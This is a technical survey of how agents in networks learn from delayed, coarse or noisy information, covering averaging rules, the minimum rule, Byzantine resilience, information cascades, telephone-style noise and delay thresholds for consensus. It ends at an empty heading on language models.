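An agent that knows the source of each piece of evidence can tell how much information it has and decide whether to wait for more. *Dynamics of Information Exchange in Endogenous Social Networks*, by Acemoglu, Bimpikis and Ozdaglar, models people who each make one irreversible choice, such as buying a product. Each person starts with one private signal about an unknown number. At random times, everyone passes on all the signals they know, each tagged with its source. People want their choice to be close to the unknown number, but they also prefer to choose early.

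The best strategy is for a person to act once the number of signals they have reaches a threshold. The threshold depends on their position in the network, the number of meetings so far and what others do. Someone who has acted stops collecting signals and can pass on only those they already had, so acting early can also deprive others of information.

Suppose the payoff is one minus the squared error, and $k$ signals reduce the expected squared error to $1/(1+k)$. Waiting for the next meeting reduces the payoff by 20% on average. A person with four signals expects a payoff of 0.8 and has nothing to gain from waiting, even if the next meeting would reveal the exact answer. In a large ring where everyone talks to their two neighbors, each person does best to act after one meeting, when they have three signals. They therefore never use signals from further away, however large the ring is.

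Slower communication makes this worse. If meetings were a third as frequent, waiting for one would reduce the payoff by 43%, and everyone in the ring would act immediately on their own signal. Labelled evidence eventually arrives in the models with steady signals, but here people may decide before it does.

A well-connected person can make waiting worthwhile. In a star with 1,000 outer members, the centre learns everyone's signal at the first meeting and passes them all on at the second. With the original frequency of meetings, each outer member does best to wait for both, and then knows the answer almost exactly. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that nearly everyone in a large society chooses well if most people are a short distance from such an information hub. Under some further conditions, this short distance is also necessary. Two standard models of random networks do not meet the distance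 condition.

People who act early ignore the value of the information they would have passed on, so a group can end up worse off than if its members had waited longer. They may also be tempted to misreport signals to keep their neighbours waiting. But if honest reporting would lead a large society to the right choices, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to lie.

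### Adopting the lowest belief

Mitra, Richards and Sundaram (2019), in *A New Approach for Distributed Hypothesis Testing with Extensions to Byzantine-Resilience*, give up averaging altogether. Each agent keeps two beliefs. Its local belief $\pi_i$ uses only its own signals and Bayes' rule. Its actual belief $\mu_i$, which it shares, is the lowest value for each state among its local belief and its neighbours' actual beliefs, rescaled to sum to one. With lags, the rule is

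$$\mu_{i,t+1}(\theta)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\min\Big\{\pi_{i,t+1}(\theta),\ \min_j\,\mu_{j,t-d_{ij}}(\theta)\Big\}.$$

If an agent assigns probability 0.9 to the true state based on its own signals and its neighbour assigns 0.5, the lower values are 0.5 for the true state and 0.1 for the false one. After rescaling these to sum to 1, the agent assigns probability 5/6 to the true state.

The rule also applies the minimum to the true state, but belief in the truth cannot shrink to zero. An agent's local belief in the truth stays above some positive number because its own signals do not rule out the true state in the long run. Suppose that from some period on, every belief in the truth, including those in transit, is at least $\eta$. Their minimum is then at least $\eta$. The divisor $Z$ is at most one because the minima cannot add up to more than the agent's local beliefs, which sum to one. Dividing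 by $Z$ therefore cannot lower the minimum, so the next belief in the truth is also at least $\eta$.

The same number limits belief in a false state. The divisor includes the entry for the true state, so it is at least $\eta$, and therefore

$$\mu_{i,t+1}(\theta)\le\frac{1}{\eta}\,\mu_{j,t-d_{ij}}(\theta)$$

for every neighbour $j$. An agent with informativeness $h$ reduces its own belief in the false state roughly like $e^{-ht}$. If its messages need $T$ periods to reach another agent over $k$ links, the other agent's belief is at most about $e^{-h(t-T)}/\eta^{k+1}$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ makes both $T$ and $\eta$ disappear in the long run. A fixed lag therefore costs a time shift but leaves the rate at $h$ or more. This argument adapts the proof for timely messages in *A Communication-Efficient Algorithm for Exponentially Fast Non-Bayesian Learning in Networks*, which mentions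 delays only as a possible extension.

Under the minimum rule, every agent rules out each false state at least as fast as the agent best informed about it could alone. In the two-agent example, both agents gain evidence worth 0.2 per period with or without a lag, though a lag of four periods leaves agent 2 five periods behind. Uninformed agents do not slow the others down. In a ring of 1,000 agents with equal influence, where only one has evidence worth 0.2 per period, averaging gives a rate of 0.0002 and the minimum rule gives 0.2, although that agent's information can take up to 999 periods to reach the others. *A Communication-Efficient Algorithm for Exponentially Fast Non-Bayesian Learning in Networks* reports that the rate also holds when the network changes, provided the links that appear over time keep everyone connected.

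The minimum rule is fast because it adopts the belief of whichever agent is most certain that a state is false. It does not pool evidence, so ten equally informative agents learn no faster than one of them would alone. It also made more errors than geometric averaging in simulations by Scala and colleagues.

### One bad neighbour

Under the minimum rule, a single wrong message can greatly reduce an agent's belief in the truth. Suppose there are two states, an agent is 99% sure of the truth, and a neighbour reports a belief in the truth of only 0.1%. The minimum rule reduces the agent's belief to 9%, whereas geometric averaging with a weight of 0.1 on that neighbour would leave it at 97%. If the neighbour made an honest mistake, later signals correct it and both agents recover. But a malicious neighbour can keep reporting that the truth is impossible, and every agent it reaches, directly or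 through others, will rule out the truth.

Mitra and colleagues therefore extend the rule to networks with "Byzantine" agents, which may send anything. *A New Approach to Distributed Hypothesis Testing and Non-Bayesian Learning* (2019) proves how well connected the network must be if up to $f$ of any agent's neighbours may be malicious. Agents that can detect a false state form the first layer. Every other agent must have at least $2f+1$ neighbours in earlier layers, so that at least $f+1$ are honest. An agent can then discard the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest reports about a state, and whatever remains lies between two honest reports.

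With one possible attacker per neighbourhood, an uninformed agent needs three neighbours in earlier layers. Agent 2 in the two-agent example has only one neighbour, so it has no protection. An agent that discards extreme reports must also wait for more than one report, so a slow link to one neighbour can delay it even if a faster neighbour has already sent the same news.

### Fewer messages

The minimum rule also works when agents rarely communicate. *A Communication-Efficient Algorithm for Exponentially Fast Non-Bayesian Learning in Networks* lets the gaps between exchanges grow by a constant factor $a$. With $a=2$, agents communicate in periods 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, which amounts to nine exchanges in the first 1,000 periods. The paper reduces the number of exchanges rather than the size of each message because latency matters more than size for messages this short.

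Agents still learn exponentially fast, but those far from the evidence learn more slowly. If agent $v$ has informativeness $h_v$ against a false state and is $n_{vi}$ links away from agent $i$, then agent $i$ rules out that state at a rate of at least

$$\max_v\,\frac{h_v}{a^{\,n_{vi}+1}}.$$

Each link divides the guaranteed rate by $a$ because an agent receives what its neighbour believed after the previous exchange, when only a fraction $1/a$ of the time had passed. The remaining factor arises because agents keep their actual beliefs fixed between exchanges. For $a=2$, the two agents in the running example have guaranteed rates of 0.1 and 0.05, and their average log-odds after 1,000 periods are about 102 and 51. Averaging with a lag of half the elapsed time gives only logarithmic growth.

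Sundaram and Mitra (2020), in *Distributed Hypothesis Testing and Social Learning in Finite Time*, reduce the messages to one bit per state. They divide time into epochs. At the start of each epoch, an agent lists every state for which its local belief, based only on its own signals, exceeds $\alpha/m$ for some chosen $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. During the epoch, agents exchange lists and keep only the states that appear on all of them. If the epoch is longer than the network's diameter, all agents end up with the same list. They start the next epoch from their local beliefs again, so later epochs can correct early mistakes.

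With probability one, every list eventually contains only the true state and stays that way. Until then, $\alpha$ affects how soon agents strike out states and how often they strike out the true one. In the two-agent example with $\alpha=0.1$, agent 1 strikes out a state when its belief in that state falls to 5%. It needs about 15 periods on average to gather that much evidence against the false state, and the probability that it ever strikes out the true state is at most 1 in 19. With $\alpha$ near one, it would strike out states sooner but would often remove the true one for a while. Sundaram and Mitra find that small values work well.

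Agents who know the network's diameter can eventually stop sending messages. They use epochs at least twice as long as the diameter, and an agent starts sending in an epoch only if its own list has changed since the previous one or a message reaches it. Half the epoch gives the messages time to spread through the network, and the other half gives the lists time to settle. Once the lists stop changing, no more messages are sent. However, no agent knows when the lists have stopped changing for good, because an unusual run of signals could still change its own.

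With a lag of $d$ on every link, each step takes $1+d$ periods, so epochs would need to be $1+d$ times as long. Agents would also need to ignore lists from earlier epochs. If epochs keep getting longer, agents don't need to know the diameter or the lag, but then they can never stop communicating.

Sundaram and Mitra also point out that any rule that leads to learning can achieve an arbitrarily high rate if agents report complete certainty in whichever state they currently favour. Once they permanently favour the true state, they report zero belief in every false state. Their choices are no better than before, as when they multiply their log-odds.

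The table compares the rules for $n$ agents and $m$ states. The rates are for the two-agent example, without a lag and with a lag of four.

| Rule | Rate, no lag | Rate, lag of four | Memory per agent | Size of a message | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric averaging | 0.1 | 0.033 | $m$ numbers | $m$ numbers | Old beliefs slow everyone |
| Running totals | 0.1 | 0.1 | About $m$ numbers per neighbour | $m$ totals, mass and timestamp | Early overconfidence; no useful time guarantee |
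| Labelled evidence | 0.2 | 0.2 | Up to $nm$ numbers | Up to $nm$ numbers | Traffic grows with the group |
| Minimum rule | 0.2 | 0.2 | $2m$ numbers | $m$ numbers | One bad neighbour can mislead everyone |
| Elimination lists | Certain in finite time | Certain in finite time, with longer epochs | $m$ numbers and a list | $m$ bits | One bad neighbour can strike out the truth |

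## Fully rational agents who see actions or noisy reports

A fixed lag does little harm if agents reason correctly and see one another's full beliefs. If they see only what others choose, or if messages change on the way, learning can slow far more than it does under a fixed lag, and in some cases it fails altogether.

### Dating a report

Suppose two agents each gain 0.1 in average log-odds per period from their own signals, with a lag of four periods on both links. In period $t$, agent 1 receives the belief that agent 2 held in period $t-5$, which contains agent 2's signals up to that period and agent 1's own signals up to period $t-10$. If agent 1 knows the lag, it can subtract its own old signals from the report and add the rest to its evidence. If agent 2 does the same, both agents' average log-odds are $0.1t+0.1(t-5)$. They grow by 0.2 per period, as they would without the lag, but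 stay 2.5 periods behind those of someone who sees every signal at once, and the lag accounts for two of those periods.

The subtraction, which agents with imperfect recall skip, works only if the agent knows the report's date. If agent 1 thought there was no lag, it would assume that the report included its signals up to period $t-2$ and subtract eight signals too many.

In larger networks, an agent must also work out what its neighbours had heard, from whom, and how much of that overlaps. *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard* (Hazła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2017) shows that this quickly becomes intractable. In its model, agents receive one signal each and then repeatedly announce which of two states they consider more likely. The second-round calculation is easy, because the first announcements reveal the neighbours' signals and the agent only has to add up log-odds. By the third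 round the calculation is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists for all networks unless P equals NP. It is also NP-hard if agents announce their full beliefs.

Even approximating an agent's belief is hard. Hazła and colleagues construct networks in which an agent should be almost certain of one state or almost certain of the other, depending on the answer to a hard puzzle, and telling these two cases apart is NP-hard. *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (2018) proves that the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is even harder.

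The obvious method is to list every combination of signals and eliminate those that contradict the announcements. If agents stand in a line, see both neighbours and receive a new signal every period, 100 signals can affect an agent's choice in period ten. If each signal has two possible values, there are about $10^{30}$ combinations.

These are worst-case results, and Hazła and colleagues give an efficient method for networks in which every agent also sees everyone its neighbours see. Allowing lags cannot make the general problem easier, because it still includes the case of zero lag. Labelled evidence avoids the difficulty because agents only have to add it up.

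### Learning from choices

An agent's choice between two options reveals much less than the agent's belief would. In the simplest model, agents act once each, in a fixed order, and each has one private signal and sees all earlier choices. Learning can stop in this model because agents see only choices. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) contrasts it with a model in which agents also see earlier signals, so the evidence keeps growing and later agents become almost certain of the truth.

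Suppose each signal is right 60% of the time and agents follow their own signal when the evidence is balanced. If the first two agents make the same choice, the third should copy them regardless of its own signal, because two signals outweigh one. Its choice then reveals nothing about its signal, so the fourth agent and everyone after it are in the same position. The group settles on the wrong choice about 31% of the time, no matter how many agents there are.

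Wrong herds cannot last if signals can be arbitrarily strong, because someone eventually receives a signal strong enough to break them, but learning is still slow. *The Speed of Sequential Asymptotic Learning* (Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz, 2017) proves that the log-odds of an observer who sees all the choices but none of the signals always grow slower than linearly in the number of agents. For Gaussian signals with informativeness $h$, the log-odds after $t$ agents are about $2\sqrt{h\ln t}$.

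If each signal has an informativeness of 0.2, an observer who sees the signals directly needs about 23 of them to reach average log-odds of 4.6. An observer who sees only choices would need about 50 billion agents, even if none of them ever chose wrongly. Once the public evidence is strong, almost everyone follows it, so one more agent doing so adds very little. The expected time until the last mistake is infinite with Gaussian signals, but it is finite if strong signals are common enough.

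### Recent choices and random ones

Agents often see old choices instead of new ones. In *Lower Bounds on the Rate of Learning in Social Networks*, Lobel, Acemoglu and colleagues (2009) study how this affects rational agents who each act once and see only one earlier choice. That choice is the most recent one in one version of the model and a random past one in the other. Each agent knows whose choice it sees.

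The theorem requires that strongly misleading signals are not too rare. For some constant $K$, the probability that a signal makes an agent almost certain of the wrong state, with doubt of at most $\epsilon$, must be at least proportional to $\epsilon^K$. Gaussian signals do not meet this condition. If it holds, the $n$th agent's probability of error is at most of the order of

$$n^{-1/(K+1)}\ \text{(most recent choice)},\qquad (\log n)^{-1/(K+1)}\ \text{(random choice)}.$$

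The paper describes the first result as "faster than a polynomial rate", but the theorem shows only that errors fall at least as fast as this power of $n$.

In the paper's example, an agent's belief based on its signal alone is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, averaged over the two states. The first agent errs 25% of the time. An agent who sees the choice of someone with error probability $e$ errs with probability $e-e^2$, so the error probability falls like $1/n$ with recent choices and like $1/\log n$ with random ones. Here $K$ is 2, so the general bounds are much weaker than these true rates. By the thousandth agent, the error probability is about 0.1% with recent choices and 8.4% with random ones. With random choices, the number of agents needed to reach 0.1% has more than 400 digits.

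Lobel and colleagues attribute the difference to repeated sampling. Each agent's choice is the most recent one only once, but in the random version later agents can sample the same early choices repeatedly, so new information enters slowly.

The same formula gives the effect of other lags. If each agent sees the choice made halfway back, so that the thousandth agent sees the 500th agent's choice, the thousandth agent still errs about 7% of the time, even though no choice has more than two observers. This suggests, more precisely, that the error rate depends on the length of the chain of observations leading back to the first agent, because each link adds one agent's private signal. For the thousandth agent, the chain has 999 links if each agent sees the choice just before their own, nine if each looks halfway back, and about seven on average if each sees a random earlier choice.

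A fixed lag shortens the chain by a constant factor. With a lag of four, each agent sees the choice made five places earlier, and the thousandth agent errs about 0.5% of the time. The group needs about five times as many agents to reach the same accuracy, so the lag slows learning for these rational agents, as it does under averaging.

### A ceiling on speed

Agents who receive new signals every period eventually learn even without seeing anyone else. In *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks*, Huang, Strack and Tamuz ask how much faster they learn if they also see their neighbours' past choices. They measure speed by the error exponent. Their agents are rational and may care about the future, so an agent might make a poor choice now to learn more from its neighbours later.

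In a strongly connected network of any size, this speed is at most twice the largest amount of log-odds that a single signal can add or subtract. The argument has four steps:

1. All agents learn equally fast, because each could copy a neighbour's last visible choice.
2. If agents learn at speed $r$, their choices are very reliable. An outsider who sees only the choices of one agent and its neighbours then gains log-odds of at least $r$ per period.
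3. An agent knows more than this outsider only because of its own signals. Their contribution cannot grow by more than the ceiling per period.
4. If $r$ were above the ceiling, the public evidence would eventually outweigh any private evidence. Agents would ignore their own signals and their choices would reveal nothing new. The probability of error would then stop falling, which contradicts the assumption that agents learn at speed $r$.

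When signals are right 90% of the time, the learning rate is at most 4.4, compared with 0.51 for a single agent. A thousand agents who see each other's choices therefore learn more slowly than ten who share their signals, so at least 99% of the thousand agents' information is lost.

The ceiling applies to the long run, but the loss also appears early in one example. Huang and colleagues calculate exact error probabilities for short-sighted agents arranged in a long line, each of whom sees both neighbours. In each of the first ten periods, these agents err more often than five agents who share their signals.

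A fixed lag should leave the ceiling unchanged, as irregular meetings do, because copying a choice made a few periods earlier only multiplies the probability of error by a constant factor.

An agent can exceed the ceiling on learning speed if nobody observes it. In a star network where the centre sees everyone and the outer agents see nobody, the outer agents' choices reveal independent evidence, so the centre learns faster as their number grows. The outer agents learn no faster than they would alone.

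### Choosing well or informing others

*The Social Learning Barrier* (Brandl, 2025) shows that learning would face a ceiling even if a planner dictated every agent's behaviour, rather than leaving agents to act in their own interest. The slowest agent's error exponent can be no higher than the informativeness of one signal, measured for the pair of states that is hardest to tell apart and, if agents differ, for the best-informed agent. For signals that are right 75% of the time, this bound is 0.549, compared with an exponent of 0.144 for an agent working alone. Four agents who shared their signals would exceed the bound, with an exponent of 0.575.

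Choices that are almost always right reveal little about private signals. If all agents almost never abandon the right choice when one state is true, they must be reluctant to abandon it even when their own signals contradict it. When the other state is true, that choice is wrong, and the same reluctance can keep everyone on it forever.

The planner can get close to this limit in a large group. If everyone sees everyone, the planner can have each agent follow its own signals when they favour one state about as strongly as they normally would if that state were true, and otherwise copy the most popular choice of the previous period. An agent's own signals rarely favour the wrong state this strongly, and the probability that they do falls at a rate close to the informativeness. In most periods, most agents' signals are strong enough to follow, so the majority is almost always right.

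Rational agents would not stick to this plan. Each could do better by always copying the majority, but the majority is reliable only because most agents follow their own signals. Brandl leaves open whether rational agents in any network can all learn faster than one agent alone when each chooses its own strategy.

The limit disappears if choices can reveal more information. If there are only two possible signals and each state has two equally good options, an agent can choose well and also reveal its latest signal by which of the two it picks.

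In *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026) return to agents who each act once. They call learning efficient if the expected total number of mistakes is finite. When agents see all earlier choices, efficient learning requires strong signals to be fairly common, meaning that the probability that a signal leaves an agent with a belief below $q$ must shrink like $q^\alpha$ with $\alpha$ below 1. In the example of Lobel and colleagues, $\alpha$ is exactly 1. If agents in that example see the most recent choice, the probability of a mistake falls like $1/n$, so the expected total number of mistakes is infinite.

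The planner in this model can decide what each agent learns about earlier choices, and can subsidise one of the two options. If learning is inefficient without intervention, no disclosure policy makes it efficient. Changing when earlier choices are released is one such policy, so removing a lag would not solve the problem. Subsidies can work, but only if the planner can offer substantial sums to infinitely many agents. The planner rarely has to pay these sums, and actual spending can be arbitrarily small.

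Brandl and colleagues attribute the failure to incentives, since a planner who could dictate behaviour would achieve efficient learning with the same signals. An agent that knows more about earlier choices relies less on its own signal, so later agents learn less from its choice.

### Choosing when to act

In the models so far, agents act in a fixed order or in every period. *Network and Timing Effects in Social Learning* (Hann-Caruthers, Pan and Tamuz, 2024) lets agents decide when to take an irreversible action, such as installing solar panels. The action pays off in one state and causes a loss in the other. Each agent has one private signal of limited strength and can wait to see whether their neighbours act.

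In an infinite line where everyone sees both neighbours, some agents with favourable signals act at once. After that, an agent acts only immediately after a neighbour acts, so action spreads by one agent per period until it reaches someone whose signal is too unfavourable. A long unbroken run is strong evidence that acting is the right decision, but such runs are rare. On average, an agent can learn only a limited amount from each side, however long it waits. Its probability of eventually making the right decision stays below a fixed level, no matter how patient agents are.

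In an infinite tree where each agent observes at least two others and observation is never mutual, this probability approaches one in some equilibria as agents become more patient. Information arrives through many separate branches, so one reluctant agent cannot block all of it. Agents in a line could also do well if someone prescribed their behaviour. Without that, they fail because they ignore how their own choices affect what others learn.

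Here too, a lag makes waiting less worthwhile. In a small example from the paper, an agent can wait one period to see what two others do. If signals are right 99% of the time, waiting raises its expected payoff by only 2%, so it is worthwhile only if the agent values a payoff one period later at 98% or more of the same payoff now. If signals are right 51% of the time, waiting raises the expected payoff by 50%, and the threshold falls to 67%. With a lag of four, the agent has to wait five periods, and the thresholds rise to 99.6% and 92% per period.

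### Messages that change on the way

Reports can also lose information because people mishear or distort them. *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (Jackson, Malladi and McAdams, 2026) models a game of telephone in which the state is either 0 or 1. Many independent sources each observe the state with some error, and their messages travel to a learner through separate chains of relays. At each step, a message gets through with probability $p$. A message of 0 that gets through turns into 1 with probability $\mu_{01}$, and a 1 turns into 0 with probability $\mu_{10}$.

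After $T$ steps, including the source's own observation, a surviving message is more likely to be a 1 in state 1 than in state 0. The difference is $M^T$, where $M=1-\mu_{01}-\mu_{10}$. The number of sources needed to learn the state grows like

$$\frac{1}{p^T M^{2T}}.$$

Suppose no message gets lost and each step reverses a message 10% of the time. A message is then right 90% of the time after one step, but only 55% of the time after ten. To reach average log-odds of 4.6, a learner needs three one-step messages, about 200 ten-step messages, or about 17,300 twenty-step messages. Long chains occur online. Jackson and colleagues cite a meme that people reposted more than 470,000 times, with a mutation rate of about 11%.

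These numbers assume that the learner knows the error rates exactly. With 20 steps and error rates of 10% in both directions, 50.6% of messages are 1s when the true state is 1. But the learner would see the same percentage in state 0 if the error rates were 10.23% from 0 to 1 and 9.77% from 1 to 0. A learner who cannot rule out those error rates cannot tell the states apart, even with infinitely many messages.

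Jackson and colleagues prove that if the learner is at all unsure about the ratio of the two error rates, its belief approaches its starting point as its distance from the sources grows, however many sources there are. They assume the learner considers a continuous range of ratios possible, though this range can be very narrow. People at different distances from the sources can therefore disagree permanently, even if they are all rational and started with the same belief.

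Knowing how many steps a message has travelled helps a learner correct for noise, much as a timestamp helps correct for lag. A learner who receives many messages after ten steps and many others after eleven can compare the two groups to see how one more step changes the messages, and so learn about the error rates.

### Lag, coarse choices and noise

The table shows what each obstacle costs rational agents.

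| Obstacle | Situation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lag | Agents see full beliefs and know their dates | A time shift |
| Fixed lag | Each agent acts once and sees one earlier choice | A lower rate, by a constant factor in the example |
| Lag that grows with time | Each agent acts once and sees one earlier choice | A much lower rate, from $1/n$ to $1/\log n$ in the example |
| Coarse choices | Agents receive new signals every period | A ceiling on the rate |
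| Coarse choices | Each agent has one signal, which can be arbitrarily strong | A lower rate |
| Coarse choices | Each agent has one signal of limited strength | Learning itself, in many networks |
| Noise | The learner knows the error rates | Many more sources |
| Noise | The learner is unsure of the error rates and the sources are far away | Learning itself |

Seeing only choices can slow learning more than careless reasoning and lag combined. If ten agents with equal influence have signals that are right 75% of the time and take geometric averages of one another's beliefs, their error exponent is 1.44, and a fixed lag should not change it. Rational agents with the same signals who see only choices cannot exceed 0.549 in any strongly connected network, even if there are a million of them and every choice is visible without a lag.

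Noise can also slow learning far more than lag does. Suppose a source whose signals are right 90% of the time sends each new signal through nine relays to a learner who knows the error rates. With a lag of four periods on every link and no noise, each signal arrives 36 periods late, but the learner still gains an average of 1.76 in log-odds per period. If each relay instead reverses 10% of the messages and there is no lag, the learner gains an average of only 0.023 per period, about 76 times less.

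## When the truth changes or corrections come too late

In all the models so far, the true state never changes, so old evidence is as useful as new evidence. If the truth changes, evidence goes out of date, and agents who hear things late stay less accurate however long they wait. Delay can also make agents' beliefs swing back and forth, depending on the rule they use.

### A moving target

Take a quantity that keeps a share of 0.9 of its value each period, such as the gap between current wages and their long-run average. Random events also change it in every period, and these changes have variance 1:

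$$\theta_{t+1}=0.9\,\theta_t+\nu_{t+1}.$$

After five periods, $0.9^5=0.59$ of the original value is left. The best prediction from an exact but five-period-old report is therefore 0.59 times the reported value, though changes since the report add an unpredictable error.

The table shows the variance of an agent's error when a neighbour reports the exact state with different lags. In the last column, the agent also takes its own measurement of the state every period, with noise of variance 2, and combines all the information optimally.

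| Lag | Age of the report | Report alone | Report and own measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 period | 1.00 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 2 periods | 1.81 | 0.870 |
| 2 | 3 periods | 2.47 | 0.920 |
| 4 | 5 periods | 3.43 | 0.935 |
| No report | – | 5.26 | 0.936 |

With a lag of four, a perfectly informed neighbour is almost useless to an agent who tracks its own measurements. The errors are the same in period 1,000 as in period 100.

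### Learning from yesterday's estimates

*Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (Dasaratha, Golub and Hak, 2023) studies rational agents who track such a quantity. Each agent acts once. It sees its neighbours' estimates from the previous period, takes one measurement and announces its best estimate. The agents who replace its neighbours in the next period then use that estimate. At best, an agent can learn the previous period's state from others. An earlier version, *Social Learning in a Dynamic Environment* (Dasaratha, Golub and Hak, 2018), uses this best case as its benchmark. With measurement noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the smallest possible error variance is $1/(1/\sigma^2+1)$, which is 0.667 for $\sigma^2 = 2$, as in the first row of the table.

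In equilibrium, each agent takes a weighted sum of its own measurement and its neighbours' estimates, after multiplying the estimates by 0.9 to allow for the change since yesterday. If $C$ is the matrix of variances and covariances of the errors in these sources, the weights are

$$w=\frac{C^{-1}\mathbf 1}{\mathbf 1^{\top}C^{-1}\mathbf 1},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. The weights stay the same over time and sum to one, as in DeGroot's model, but here they follow from the quality of the information and can be negative. Suppose two sources have error variances of 1 and 2, and their errors have a covariance of 1.2. The formula gives the first source a weight of 1.33 and the second a weight of −0.33. The second source is useful mainly because it reveals part of the error in the first.

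Negative weights help agents remove old news. In an example from the paper, the state each period equals its previous value plus a random change with variance 1. One source knows the state. Many media outlets see the source's announcement from the previous period and also take their own measurements. The public sees only the outlets' reports from the previous period.

If every outlet's measurement has noise of variance 1, each outlet weights its measurement and the source's old announcement equally. Averaging over many outlets removes the noise, but the public's estimate is still an equal mix of yesterday's state and the state the day before. Its error variance as an estimate of yesterday's state is 0.25, however many outlets there are.

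Now suppose half of the outlets take worse measurements, with noise of variance 3. They give their measurements a weight of one quarter, so their average contains a quarter of yesterday's state and three quarters of the state before it. Subtracting twice their average from three times the better outlets' average cancels the older state and leaves yesterday's state plus some noise. With 100 outlets, making half of them less accurate lowers the error variance of the public's estimate to 0.06.

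Dasaratha and colleagues prove that this works in a large class of random networks. If agents have many neighbours with at least two different levels of measurement noise, there is an equilibrium in which everyone learns yesterday's state almost exactly. If all agents have equally noisy measurements, some networks never get close to this benchmark, whatever their size. In a very large network where everyone hears everyone and the noise has variance 2, the paper's formulas give an error variance of 0.82, compared with 0.67 for the benchmark. The gap can become arbitrarily large when the state changes slowly and measurements are poor.

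Agents benefit from having different kinds of neighbours only if they understand how those neighbours' errors are related. Agents who use only positive weights cannot subtract old news, so they fall short of the benchmark even in large networks, unless some of them ignore their neighbours almost completely. The averaging rules in earlier sections all have this limitation, but it does little harm when the state is fixed, because old news stays true.

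Under fixed trust weights, an agent's influence does not depend on the quality of its signals, but here rational agents pay more attention to well-informed neighbours. In simulated networks of 40 agents with five links each, agents whose signals had a noise variance of 1 had about six times as much influence as those with a variance of 2.

### Forgetting on purpose

A state can also stay fixed for a long time and then switch. Agents who use ordinary geometric averaging adapt slowly because they have to unlearn everything they learned before the switch. Bordignon, Matta and Sayed (2020), in *Adaptive Social Learning*, simulate ten agents who try to predict whether the weather will be sunny, cloudy or rainy. The true state switches from sunny to rainy in period 200. The agent they plot starts to change its mind only around period 350, then favours "cloudy" for a while, and settles on "rainy"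 around period 550.

Their remedy is to discount old evidence by a share $\delta$ in every period. In the form of the geometric rule used so far, this gives

$$x_i(t+1)=(1-\delta)\sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j(t)+y_i(t+1).$$

(The paper's main version also multiplies the new evidence by $\delta$, which scales all log-odds equally and does not change which state an agent favours.) The weights on old beliefs now sum to less than one, so agents cannot become certain when the state is fixed. Here that is intended, because it leaves them able to change their minds.

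In the running two-agent example with $\delta=0.05$, the agents' average log-odds settle around 2 instead of growing forever. After a switch, their average log-odds in favour of the new truth start at −2 and reach zero within 14 periods, however long the old state lasted. The table shows how $\delta$ affects this delay and the agents' errors when the state has not switched recently.

| Rule | Periods to favour the new state | Agent 1's errors | Agent 2's errors |
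|---|---|---|---|
| No discount, switch in period 200 | 200 | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
| $\delta=0.02$ | 35 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $\delta=0.05$ | 14 | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| $\delta=0.1$ | 7 | 11% | 8% |
| $\delta=0.05$, lag of four | 40 | 1.2% | 0.3% |

Bordignon and colleagues prove that this trade-off is general. As $\delta$ gets smaller, agents take longer to adapt, while the steady probability of error falls exponentially with $1/\delta$.

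In the last row of the table, a lag no longer lowers the agents' average log-odds, because log-odds that have stopped growing are on average as high in an old message as in a new one. Instead, the lag makes evidence circulate for longer, so agents average over more measurements. They make fewer errors while the state is fixed but take almost three times as long to notice a switch. The lag is still a poor way to reduce errors, because without one, agents could also react within 40 periods by setting $\delta$ to 0.0175, and both would then err less than 0.1% of the time.

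### Corrections that overshoot

When agents average with non-negative weights and keep their own beliefs up to date, a fixed lag cannot make their disagreements grow. Without new evidence, every new belief is an average of beliefs that someone held recently, so it lies between the highest and the lowest of them. Beliefs may swing for a while, but this can happen even without a lag. For example, if two agents each give a weight of 0.1 to their own current belief and 0.9 to the other's, their disagreement changes sign every period but shrinks by a fifth each time.

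Things change if agents correct their beliefs by a difference that is itself out of date. Suppose an agent compares its neighbour's old belief with its own equally old belief and moves its current belief by that difference. It may be correcting a disagreement that no longer exists. In continuous time, this rule is

$$\dot x_i(t)=\sum_j w_{ij}\big(x_j(t-\tau)-x_i(t-\tau)\big),$$

where $\dot x_i$ is the speed at which agent $i$'s belief changes, $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the link and $\tau$ is the lag.

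The network's *Laplacian* determines how much lag the rule can tolerate. This is a matrix $L$ with one row and one column per agent. Each diagonal entry is the total strength of an agent's links, and each other entry is minus the strength of the link between two agents. The rule then becomes $\dot x(t)=-L\,x(t-\tau)$. Each eigenvalue of $L$ belongs to a pattern of disagreement and gives the speed at which that pattern would shrink without a lag. The eigenvalue zero belongs to complete agreement. In a connected network with two-way links, agents reach agreement if and only if

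$$\tau<\frac{\pi}{2\lambda_{\max}},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue.

A pattern of disagreement $y$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ follows $\dot y(t)=-\lambda\,y(t-\tau)$. At the threshold, the correction arrives exactly a quarter of a cycle late, so $y=\cos(\lambda t)$ is a solution. The correction is strongest when the disagreement reaches zero, and it pushes the disagreement equally far to the other side. The swings die out if the lag is shorter and grow if it is longer.

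For four agents who all hear each other through links of strength one, the Laplacian $L$ has 3 on the diagonal and −1 everywhere else. If one agent is at 1, another at −1 and the other two at 0, multiplying by $L$ gives 4, −4, 0 and 0, so this pattern has eigenvalue 4, as does every other pattern of disagreement among these agents. The delay threshold is therefore $\pi/8$, or about 0.39 units of time.

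The threshold comes from *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays* (Olfati-Saber and Murray, 2004), which also relates the smallest non-zero eigenvalue to the speed of agreement. More links can therefore make a network faster but less tolerant of delay. If 100 agents all hear each other through links of strength one, every non-zero eigenvalue is 100. They agree 25 times as fast as the group of four when there is no lag, but tolerate a lag of only 0.016. In a ring with an even number of agents, the largest eigenvalue is always 4, so the tolerable lag stays at 0.39 however large the ring is. A later survey, *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi Agent Systems* (Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray, 2007), covers delays, link failures and changing networks.

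### Delayed verification among language models

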